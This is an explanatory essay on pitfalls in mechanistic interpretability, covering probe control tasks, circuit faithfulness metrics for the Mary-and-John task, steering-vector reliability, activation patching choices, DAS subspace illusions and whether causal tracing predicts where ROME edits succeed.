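|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The linear probe's 97.2% accuracy is better evidence about the vectors than the large MLP's 97.3%, the highest of the three, because the linear probe is much worse at memorising. The MLP also gets 92.8% on tags that have nothing to do with grammar, so we can learn little about the vectors from its 97.3%.

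Newcomers often plot probe accuracy by layer to find where a model "stores" a property. Results from ELMo, a 2018 recurrent model rather than a transformer, show how this can mislead. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity, which is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task that gives each word a random label, was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). This is possibly because the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, which helps with both tasks.

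Other researchers have criticised the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in the control, so the best strategy for the control is pure memorisation, which makes it unlike any real language task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case in which selectivity contradicted the paper's other tests. Its new probing method scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison. But each random tag depends on the word's identity, which the model's vectors encode, so a high control score needn't come from the probe's own capacity.

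A control is most useful when it targets a shortcut that the study's probe could take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (November 2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict whether patching in a state from a chain of reasoning would succeed. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting the state's position. To test for this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. Position therefore can't explain all of their success.

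### Predicting what people know about a word

In the other half of their study, Abdelhalim and colleagues tested a related method called property inference. Psychologists have collected lists of properties that people associate with concepts, such as "is an animal" and "has fur" for a dog. Researchers train a regression to predict these properties from a model's word vectors, and often take success as a sign that the model has this knowledge.

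Abdelhalim and colleagues used a regression to predict concepts' properties from BERT's vectors, taken from before the first layer. One of their datasets has 541 concepts and 2,526 properties. The score compares the ten properties that the regression ranks highest with the concept's real properties, and a perfect score is 1. To find the highest score the method could reach, they also ran the regression with the property lists themselves as input.

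| Properties to predict | Score from BERT's vectors | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Shuffled among concepts | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Random numbers | 0.01 | not reported |

A score of 0.25 is close to the method's ceiling, even though it looks poor. The method scores only 0.27 even when its input is the answer.

They then replaced each concept's true category with a random one, so that a dog might be labeled a vegetable, and left its other properties alone. The score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. Because the other properties were still correct, an average over all of them could fall only slightly, so their conclusion that the method is insensitive to meaning is too strong. The result does show that the overall score can't be used to tell whether the vectors contain the category, which is what someone studying abstraction wants to know.

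The paper also overstates how well the shuffled properties score. Its text describes them as reaching "nearly the same scores" as the real ones, but they score 0.10, well under half of the real properties' 0.25. The two other datasets show similar gaps (0.06 against 0.18, and 0.30 against 0.74). The shuffled score is close only to its own ceiling. So the structure of the data can produce part of a score by itself, but most of the 0.25 depends on matching the right properties to the right words.

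Another test replaced people's ratings of concepts with differences in word length and still found high correlations. The paper calls these values meaningless, and they are meaningless as descriptions of concepts. But BERT's vectors may well contain information about spelling. If so, the regression detected real information in the vectors, and the experiment shows only that they contain many things besides meaning.

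### From predictable to used

Even a very selective probe shows only that the information is present in the model's activations. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (April 2026) tested which information a model uses on sequences such as "( [ ] )", where it has to close the most recent open bracket. Probes could read that bracket, the nesting depth and distances within the nested structure from the activations. Removing the directions the probes had found for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, while blocking attention to the most recent open bracket ruined it. The two effects aren't directly comparable in size because the interventions are of different kinds, but there is little sign that the model needed those directions.

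A position can also affect the answer when a probe recovers little from it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activations at the image patches that showed the objects changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count there. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a position doesn't matter. In the final layer, a probe could read the count accurately from those same positions, but replacing their activations no longer changed the answer.

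A probe's direction can also be a poor guide to which features affect behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (September 2026) split a probe for true and false statements into SAE features. The features closest to the probe's direction were often not the ones whose removal changed the model's behaviour. Removing features chosen by activation as well as direction changed it nearly three times as often, though still in only 17.6% of cases. This makes sense because a feature can point exactly along the probe's direction but rarely be active.

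### Simplified models that match only on familiar data

Even if a researcher has shown that a model uses some pattern, that description of the model may fail on new kinds of input. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested this by turning common simplifications into working models.

Researchers often plot high-dimensional vectors along the few directions in which they vary most and use the plot to explain the model. This assumes that the omitted directions don't matter. Friedman and colleagues removed the omitted directions from a model's queries and keys and checked whether the simplified model's predictions matched the original's.

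"Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models" first examines two-layer transformers trained on sequences of 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The task was to predict a closing bracket far from its opening one. On patterns of opening and closing that had occurred in training, a simplified model with the second layer's queries and keys reduced to four dimensions agreed with the original nearly 100% of the time. On new patterns, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified model often gave different answers. A researcher who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original generalises.

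Another simplification instead overestimated the model's accuracy. The second layer gives almost all of its attention to one bracket, so Friedman and colleagues replaced its attention weights with a 1 for the top bracket and a 0 for the rest. The simplified version matched the original on new patterns. On brackets nested more than ten deep, the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified version did slightly better. It left out the small weights on other brackets, which contributed to the original's errors there.

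They found similar gaps in four-layer models trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplified versions agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but agreement did not drop on more deeply nested Java. The largest gap was for names that had already appeared in the code. After they simplified a single head, which seemed to be an induction head, agreement on these names fell to 75% on Java and to as low as 61% on the other languages.

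Friedman and colleagues suggest that a feature can account for little of the variation in familiar data and still matter on new data. In the bracket models, for instance, the simplified vectors captured whether the depth was odd or even but lost finer distinctions. The models were small and the researchers simplified one component at a time, so the results don't show how large the gaps would be in a modern language model.

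### The Mary-and-John circuit on other sentences

The same question arises for circuits. Wang and colleagues describe a circuit in GPT-2 Small that rules out the name that occurs twice. If so, it should fail when both names occur twice. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tests this by adding "Mary was happy" to the prompt before John gives the drink. In another version, "Mary" occurs three times.

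The circuit's faithfulness score is its logit difference divided by the full model's. A score of 1 means the two are equal.

| Sentence | Full model | Circuit alone | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original form | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

A value of 1.285 means that the circuit behaves differently from the model it is supposed to explain, and the mismatch is greater at 2.586. A newcomer could easily misread 1.285 as better than perfect.

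The test itself caused much of this difference. To run the circuit alone, Nainani and colleagues replaced everything outside it with averages. This left the second "John" as the only token whose repetition the duplicate-token heads could detect, so the circuit received a signal to avoid "John" but not "Mary". In the full model, a later head divides its attention between the second "John" and the second "Mary". The averaging removed this difficulty, which had made the sentence a good test.

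Next they searched for new circuits on the altered sentences. The new circuits contained all of the original heads, and the overlap in connections was 92% and 85%. So the components carried over well, even though ruling out the repeated name can't fully explain what they do.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits fell into two clear groups according to the order of the names. In the ABBA group, the right answer comes first ("Mary and John ... John"), and in the BABA group it comes second ("John and Mary ... John"). Name mover 9.9 takes part in both but receives very different signals. For BABA prompts, the signal seems to mark "Mary" as the second item of a pair, which can't work when she comes first. (A language model wrote the descriptions of these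 signals, and Franco and colleagues treat them as suggestive only.)

In Pythia-160M, the circuits fell into groups based on how the sentence was worded. So even when one list of heads is correct for every prompt, the model can be finding the answer in more than one way.

### One circuit, many scores

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) retested Wang and colleagues' circuit, which had a published faithfulness score of 87%. With the circuit unchanged, varying the details of the test could move the score above 100% or below 0%.

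Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of whole heads outside the circuit. When Miller and colleagues instead replaced the individual connections outside it, at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100%. Scores fell when they substituted values from another prompt instead of averages, or when they ignored token positions. Scores were also higher for BABA prompts than ABBA prompts.

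Even the order of the arithmetic matters. Take two prompts with these invented logit differences:

| | Full model | Circuit | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 90% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 500% |
| Average | 2.05 | 2.05 | 295% |

Dividing the average differences gives 2.05 / 2.05, or 100%. Averaging the two percentages gives 295%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, and Miller and colleagues found that averaging the percentages gave substantially higher scores on the real circuit. On a few prompts the circuit scored tens of thousands of per cent.

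Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that such extreme scores are mostly harmless because they occur mainly where the model's own preference is close to zero, which turns a small gap into a huge percentage. In the example, the circuit misses by 0.4 on both prompts. Wu and colleagues found that the gap itself tended to be smaller on the prompts with the worst scores. This addresses the extreme values well, but it doesn't explain why the median depends on the ablation method.

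Miller and colleagues argue that some of these choices change the task the circuit is tested on. With zero ablation, the circuit must include whatever makes the model predict a name at all. If ablated activations are instead replaced with averages over similar sentences, those averages supply that information, and the circuit only has to determine which name to predict.

Which circuit counts as "correct" can depend on the ablation method, as experiments on tiny transformers compiled from known programs show. In one of these transformers, a connection carried only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. The connection belongs in the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys this information, but not when values are substituted from another input, which leaves it intact. Three automatic circuit-finding methods had looked imperfect when researchers compared their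 results, found by substitution, with a reference circuit based on zero ablation. When the reference was also based on substitution, all three could recover the circuit perfectly.

### Circuits in larger models

A faithfulness score close to 1 doesn't show that the model has a single mechanism for the task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) demonstrated this in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* by searching for a circuit on each of two tasks that Llama-3.1-8B handles differently, and on an equal mixture of both. One task was addition. In the other, the prompt states which object is in which box, such as a key in one and a rose in another, and the model has to name the object in one of them.

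| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit does well on both tasks, but its scores don't show that it contains two mechanisms. Of its connections, 15% appeared only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 28% in both.

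Rai and colleagues then checked whether the same kind of mixture can go unnoticed within a single task. They wrote several versions of each of four tasks and tested circuits from one version on another in GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Of 136 pairs, the circuits transferred in both directions in 43, in only one direction in 86, and in neither in 7. In Qwen, a circuit found on questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. By contrast, circuits for continuing a repeated sequence transferred in both directions in all nine pairs.

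Wu and colleagues are more pessimistic. In GPT-2 Small, they found that the sentence templates for subject-verb agreement fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no connections. Since nobody can test every possible template, they argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable. They also examined models trained to have very few nonzero weights, hoping that this would force the templates to share a circuit. The templates' circuits did overlap more, but for one coding task the overlap with circuits for other tasks rose about as much, so the increase may reflect only that these models reuse the same parts across tasks.

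*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (October 2026) reports a subject-verb agreement circuit that carried over much better. Its sufficiency, a measure of how far the circuit can control the verb by itself, was 83% on one template. Sufficiency stayed between 81% and 88% for most changes to the template, but not when an adverb was added before the verb. The circuit also worked with new subjects and verbs and on natural sentences. Activations copied from one template usually controlled the verb in another, though those from the simplest template did not transfer well to the rest.

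The two results may conflict less than they seem, because Wu and colleagues compared lists of connections, while the October study tested whether the circuit still worked. Connection overlap predicts function only roughly. In Rai and colleagues' tests, the median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for those that transferred in one, and 0.45 for those that transferred in neither.

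An overlap figure also needs a baseline. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (May 2026) studied how models rate text, for example how grammatical a sentence is. In one case in Qwen2.5-7B, circuits found before and after rewording the instruction shared 74.9% of their connections. Circuits found on two halves of the same data shared only 65% to 70%, so the rewording changed the circuit no more than a new sample of data would. Random circuits shared less than 5%. Renaming the labelled fields in the prompt as well reduced the overlap further. *Query Circuits* (2025) found a smaller common core. Its circuits for different phrasings of one Mary-and-John prompt could each have up to about 500 connections, and 66 connections appeared in all of them.

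Whether a circuit carries over to a new format sometimes predicts whether the ability does. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on problems such as "44 + 22 =" and on the same problems written in English, Spanish and Italian words. Median accuracy was 87.4% with digits, 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian. For each format, they defined the circuit as the 1% of MLP units that contributed most to the model's answer. The average overlap with the digit circuit was 0.145 for English, 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian, compared with about 0.005 for two random selections.

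Models with more overlap were more accurate in English (a correlation of 0.75) and Spanish (0.58), but the result for Italian was not significant. On individual problems written in words, the models almost never succeeded when the digit circuit was barely active, and they often failed even when it was active. A circuit found on digits therefore poorly explains how these models handle many of the problems in words. The model's uncertainty about its next token predicted success as well as the circuit did in English, and better in Spanish and Italian.

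A circuit found in one model may not carry over to another. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (June 2026) looked for familiar types of attention head in three models of about a billion parameters on the Mary-and-John task. In Pythia 1B, removing the previous-token heads lowered success by 82 percentage points, while removing only the heads that attend like name movers raised it by 7 points. In OLMo, removing the previous-token heads raised success by 6 points, and the task depended on late heads that attend to the giver's name.

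The paper concludes that the name-mover pattern in Pythia accompanies the answer without causing it. That may be too strong, because the paper also describes the late heads as a redundant route, and GPT-2 Small's performance also barely drops when its name movers are removed. But anyone who labelled the Pythia heads by their attention patterns and assumed they played the same roles as in GPT-2 Small would have misjudged which heads matter most to the model's performance.

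### Averages that hide opposite effects

Most of these results are averages over a dataset, and an average can have the expected sign even when the effect is reversed on many examples. If an intervention raises the logit difference by 3 on 60 prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other 40, the mean effect is +1. A reader who sees only the mean could conclude that the intervention works in general.

*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* gives an example from the Mary-and-John task. An SAE feature seemed important to the whole task because ablating it had the expected effect on average. But the feature was involved only in BABA prompts, and its effect on those was enough to make the average over both name orders positive.

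Steering vectors show the problem on a larger scale. A researcher makes one by taking the average difference between a model's activations on answers that show some behaviour and on answers that don't. Adding this vector to the residual stream should make the behaviour more likely. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 40 datasets of two-choice questions with Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B. In several datasets, the vector made the intended answer less likely on almost half of the questions. On questions about gun rights, strengthening the vector made the intended answer steadily more likely on average, but less likely on many individual questions.

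Part of the variation came from irrelevant details. Some vectors worked better when the intended answer was option A, and others when it was option B. Whether the intended answer was "Yes" or "No" also mattered. Tan and colleagues had balanced both factors in the training data, so the vectors couldn't have just learned to favour one letter or word. These factors explained much of the variation in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others. The vectors usually still worked after a change to the system or user prompt, but less well on average, especially in Qwen.

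In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tried seven ways of writing the prompts used to make the vectors, again with Llama-2-7B. All seven had a positive average effect, but about a third of the questions moved in the wrong direction, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across 36 datasets. Vectors made from the same questions with different prompts performed similarly, but the cosine similarity between two of them could be as low as 0.07. Successful steering with one vector is therefore weak evidence that the model itself uses that direction for the behaviour.

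Steering was most reliable on datasets where the activation differences for individual questions pointed in similar directions. When the directions varied widely, averaging the differences still produced a vector, but it represented few of the questions well.

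## Does an intervention prove the reading right?

Guides for beginners advise checking a reading by changing the model's internals. The tutorial *How-to Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability* makes activation patching its first method for any new behaviour. In one example, GPT-2 Small should continue "Her name was Alex Hart. Tomorrow at lunch time Alex" with "Hart". The tutorial runs the model on the same text with "Carroll" as the surname, saves the residual stream at the surname halfway through the model, and copies it into the original run. The model then gives "Carroll" a higher probability than "Hart".

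If patching a position changes the model's answer, the answer depends on what that position holds, which a probe's accuracy can't show. But the result also depends on what the experimenter patches in, which run receives it and how they score the outcome. A patch can even change the answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

### What replaces the original value

Suppose a head adds 5 to the logit difference on the original sentence, 3 on an altered one and 4 on average over many similar sentences, and later layers don't respond to changes in its output. Replacing the output with zero lowers the logit difference by 5, which includes everything the head contributes to sentences of this kind. Replacing it with the average output lowers the difference by 1, which measures how far the head's contribution on this sentence departs from its average. Replacing it with the output from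 the altered sentence lowers the difference by 2, which measures only how the head's contribution differs between the two sentences.

Some researchers object that zeros and averages take the model too far from activations that could really occur. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports this argument, and prefers values from another input because more interpretability projects have used them. The choice of other input limits what the patch can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the components that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation finds those that deal with the language. Neither patch finds components that behave the same way on the two prompts it compares.

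Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that patching results on the Mary-and-John task depended on which names they altered. Patching missed most of the three name movers when they altered only the second "John", but almost every version of the method found all three when they altered the two earlier names instead.

Some studies create the altered input by adding random noise to the vectors of the key words. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping in a similar word, using 145 pairs of factual prompts and GPT-2 XL. They restored the original activations of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, at the last token of the subject. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, which a newcomer could take as the place where the model stores facts. With swapped subjects, the peak hardly stood out. When they varied the number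 of restored layers, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects.

Noise may disrupt the mechanism as well as remove the information. On normal Mary-and-John sentences, the name mover heads gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. Swapping the names kept this pattern with their roles exchanged, but adding noise split the attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the S-inhibition heads brought back the whole logit difference after a swap but only about half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative. They recommend swaps where possible but don't claim that results from noise are wrong. On some arithmetic tasks, swaps gave the sharper peaks.

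Restoring several layers together can also exaggerate a peak. With noise and windows of three, five and ten layers, the peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the same layers' separate effects. The layers may do something together that none does alone, so a peak at layer 16 in such a plot reflects the group of layers around layer 16.

### Restoring a value or corrupting it

An experimenter can copy a value from the original run into the altered run and see whether the right answer returns, or copy a value from the altered run into the original and see whether the right answer disappears. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first denoising and the second noising, although neither requires noise. The experimenter can find different components depending on the direction.

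Suppose component C produces the answer only if A and B are both active. In the original run A and B are both 1, and in the altered run both are 0. Restoring A in the altered run gives A = 1 and B = 0, so C stays at 0 and the answer is not restored. Corrupting A in the original run gives A = 0 and B = 1, so C falls to 0 and no longer produces the answer.

Now suppose that either A or B is enough to produce the answer. Restoring A brings the answer back, but corrupting A doesn't change the answer, because B is still 1.

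| Circuit | Restoring one component finds | Corrupting one component finds |
|---|---|---|
| C = A and B | C | A, B and C |
| C = A or B | A, B and C | C |

Someone who only restores values could conclude that A and B play no part in the first circuit, and someone who only corrupts values could conclude that they play no part in the second. The name movers and their backups in GPT-2 Small resemble the second circuit, because self-repair hides much of the effect of losing one group.

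Restoring tests whether a component is sufficient to bring the answer back, and corrupting tests whether it is necessary to keep the answer. "Sufficient" can mislead, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's example of a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", but only because its saved value already includes the effect of the head. Corrupting shows that the head, the neuron and both word vectors are all necessary.

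### Logit difference or probability

The measure can change the result as much as the patch does. In the GPT-2 XL experiment with swapped subjects, Zhang and Nanda compared the total effect of restoring MLP layers at the subject's last token with the total effect at its middle tokens. The effect at the last token was 4.33 times as large when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times as large when measured by logit difference. With noise instead of swapped subjects, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the choice of measure changed which tokens appeared to matter more.

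Measuring probability can also hide components that work against the answer. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as found if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which here meant lowering the probability of "Mary" by at least 0.027. But that probability was only 0.03 in the altered run, so even a head that removed nearly all of it would barely qualify. They missed negative name mover 11.10, which lowered it by 0.022. When they measured logit difference instead, they found both negative heads. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability of the original answer fell to 0.0005, which was too low for either negative head to show up by that measure.

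Heimersheim and Nanda also trust logit difference most, but note that damage to the model can look like success. Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 in the original run and −3.5 in the altered run. A patch that leaves the model with no preference between the names moves the difference to 0, halfway back to the original, and so scores as a 50% recovery. Checking the two logits separately shows whether the right name's logit rose or only the wrong name's fell. Counting correct answers instead misses any component that contributes a good deal but doesn't change the answer by itself.

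### How a patched direction can mislead

Features may lie along directions that mix many neurons, so researchers also patch single directions instead of whole components. They replace only the part of an activation that lies along a vector v of length 1:

patched = b + (v · a − v · b) v

Here b is the activation in the current run and a is the activation on the other input. Distributed alignment search (DAS) adjusts v by gradient descent until patching along it changes the answers as the researcher's hypothesis predicts.

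Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how a direction can pass this test without playing any part in the normal computation. Imagine a component with two neurons. The first is 1 on one input and −1 on another, but nothing later reads it. The second is always 0, but the output would include twice its value if it ever changed. The signal itself, 1 or −1, goes around the component, so

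output = signal + 2 × second neuron

Now patch from the input 1 into the input −1 along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2:

1. The two activations are a = (1, 0) and b = (−1, 0).
2. Their values along v are 1/√2 and −1/√2, a difference of √2.
3. The patch adds √2 × v = (1, 1) to b, which gives (0, 1).
4. The output becomes −1 + 2 × 1 = 1, exactly as if the input had been 1.

| What the patch replaces | Neurons afterwards | Output |
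|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| The first neuron | (1, 0) | −1 |
| The second neuron | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| Both neurons | (1, 0) | −1 |
| The diagonal direction | (0, 1) | 1 |

The diagonal combines two neurons. The first differs between the inputs but has no effect, while the second could have an effect but never varies. Patching along the diagonal uses the difference in the first neuron to switch on the second, which creates an activation that neither input produces.

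Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. On the Mary-and-John task, S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 pass the name movers information about which name's position to avoid. The layer 8 MLP lies between the two groups, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it. Its 3,072 neurons write into a stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on anything later.

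They used DAS to look for the position signal in this MLP layer and in the residual stream after layer 8. The score is the share of the logit difference that a patch removes on new sentences. At 100% the model has no preference on average, and above 100% the preference reverses.

| What the patch replaces | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
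| That direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The ignored part alone | 0% | 13.9% |
| All activations at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

(For the residual stream, "ignored" means ignored by the name movers' queries.)

The 46.7% isn't enough reason to add the MLP layer to the circuit, as a newcomer who saw only that figure would do. Most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that can't influence the output by itself, and replacing the whole layer slightly helps the right answer. DAS also found a direction with an even stronger effect when the researchers replaced the MLP weights with random ones, so finding such a direction is weak evidence about what this layer learned.

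The residual-stream direction passed the same tests. At a given token position, every later layer reads from the residual stream, so the signal can't bypass a patch there as it bypasses the MLP layer. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching in the residual stream and adding other tests of what the direction does. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows this advice and picks subspaces by how independent they are of one another rather than by their effect when patched.

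### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend DAS, which several of them helped to develop. They regard these effects as normal in distributed representations. Activations naturally vary along some directions that later weights ignore, so a sound direction may also have an ignored part, and removing that part may weaken a sound explanation.

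Wu and colleagues use Makelov and colleagues' own toy network as their example. It has the two neurons above and a third that carries the signal, so the third is plainly the right one to patch. If the input is 1 and the patch comes from an input of 5, the output should become 5. Wu and colleagues calculate that removing the ignored part of the third neuron's direction lowers the output to 1.8, a loss of 80% of the effect.

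That figure depends on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1, as the definition of a direction patch requires, makes the output 5 again. But the diagonal direction then passes the test in full too, because a single output number depends on only one direction in the hidden layer. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions when all three neurons belong to one component. It can distinguish them when the signal travels outside the component, as it does in the table of two neurons and, Makelov and colleagues believe, in GPT-2. They acknowledge that their conclusion assumes MLP layers and attention heads are meaningful units. If the coordinates of different components can be mixed freely, the illusory direction can look like the real one.

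Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 effect too small to count. Patching the MLP direction made the model prefer the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual-stream direction. They add that losing a large share of a tiny logit difference means little, since a fall in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would score about 50%. This objection is weaker here because the average logit difference was about 3.5, and losing 46.7% of that would cut the odds from about 33 to 1 to between 6 and 7 to 1. Counting changed answers also misses partial contributions. When Wu and colleagues searched each head in layer 8 separately, they got 0% for all of them, including the layer's two S-inhibition heads.

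Their criticism of another experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues also found directions in GPT-2 XL that change a fact the model states, for example by making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. But they fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so it may only make the model answer one fact's prompt with the other fact's answer.

The two groups largely agree on the Mary-and-John measurements, since Wu and colleagues' rerun also gave about 70% for the residual stream and 4% for the MLP layer. They disagree about how to describe the MLP layer. It might contain two position signals that normally cancel, so that the patch reveals real structure by disturbing one of them, or it might contain no such signal until the patch creates one. Makelov and colleagues favour the second description, partly because they expect to find a direction like this in any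 MLP layer between two components that pass a feature along the residual stream. The result with random weights supports them, but they concede that nobody has a satisfactory definition of the true mechanism to check against.

### Patches that leave the normal range

Even a patch that nobody optimised can produce an activation the model wouldn't normally produce. If a model's normal activations fill a disc of radius 1, copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from its centre. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that, with enough samples, patching coordinates produces activations outside the normal region for almost any shape of region except a box aligned with the axes. They also found such activations in practice with DAS, SAE reconstructions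 and patches along an average difference.

Grant and colleagues call a departure from normal activations harmless if it doesn't change what later layers compute, and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway. A departure that is harmless for one claim can still undermine another. In a 7-billion-parameter model, adding a penalty to the DAS search kept patched activations closer to normal ones without reducing accuracy, but Grant and colleagues present this only as a first step.

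One safeguard is to distrust patches that produce activations far from normal ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, flags such patches by Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much each dimension normally varies and how the dimensions vary together. The library labels a flagged patch "pernicious" if the patch's effect is at least a tenth of the original difference, so even a genuine mechanism can get the label if its effect is large.

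Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether distance works as a warning by planting hidden pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, but a patch could switch them on. The researchers switched them off again to see which patches had worked because of them. They then measured how often each warning score ranked a success through a planted pathway above a genuine one (guessing gives 0.5).

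On a task of choosing "he" or "she", the distance to the nearest normal activation scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so patches that used the wrong pathway tended to be closer to normal activations than genuine patches were. Scores for Mahalanobis distance ranged from 0.32 in one setting to 0.82 in another.

In a better test, Liu and Chen applied the patch, then forced later neurons to stay within the ranges they show in ordinary runs with the same answer. They measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. The score was 0.82 or more when a pathway pushed individual neurons outside those ranges. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. Comparing whole patterns of activity helped in only some of these cases.

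Optimised searches were especially likely to find the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, when the pathways pushed neurons outside their ranges, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes came mainly through those pathways. A search that rewards only the right output does not favour the natural route. The problem is worse with more flexible searches. Grant and colleagues cite a 2025 argument that, under certain assumptions, a powerful enough nonlinear search could match a network to any algorithm.

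In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, however, at most 0.8% of successful patches relied on later neurons outside their normal ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B the share was about 30% for subject-verb agreement at the final token, but only when Liu and Chen kept DAS from using the directions most likely to carry the real signal. The low figures suggest the problem is uncommon in ordinary residual-stream patching. They don't settle the argument about MLP layers, because Liu and Chen patched only the residual stream, and their test can miss pathways that keep each neuron within its range.

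### Where a fact is and where an edit works

If tracing locates a fact in certain layers, and permanently editing the weights of one of those layers changes the fact, the edit may seem to be the strongest confirmation of the tracing. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this inference on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, could state correctly. To locate each fact, they added noise to the subject and restored MLP activations five layers at a time. They then edited single layers with ROME, a 2022 method that changes the output weights of one MLP layer so that the model states something new, for example that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden.

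At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, the correlation between the tracing effect and the edit's success was −0.13. In most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

ROME's average scores were above 96% in every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But they also tried fine-tuning, where success varied more, and other tasks such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. It helped most when the edit had to work on the same kind of noisy input that tracing uses.

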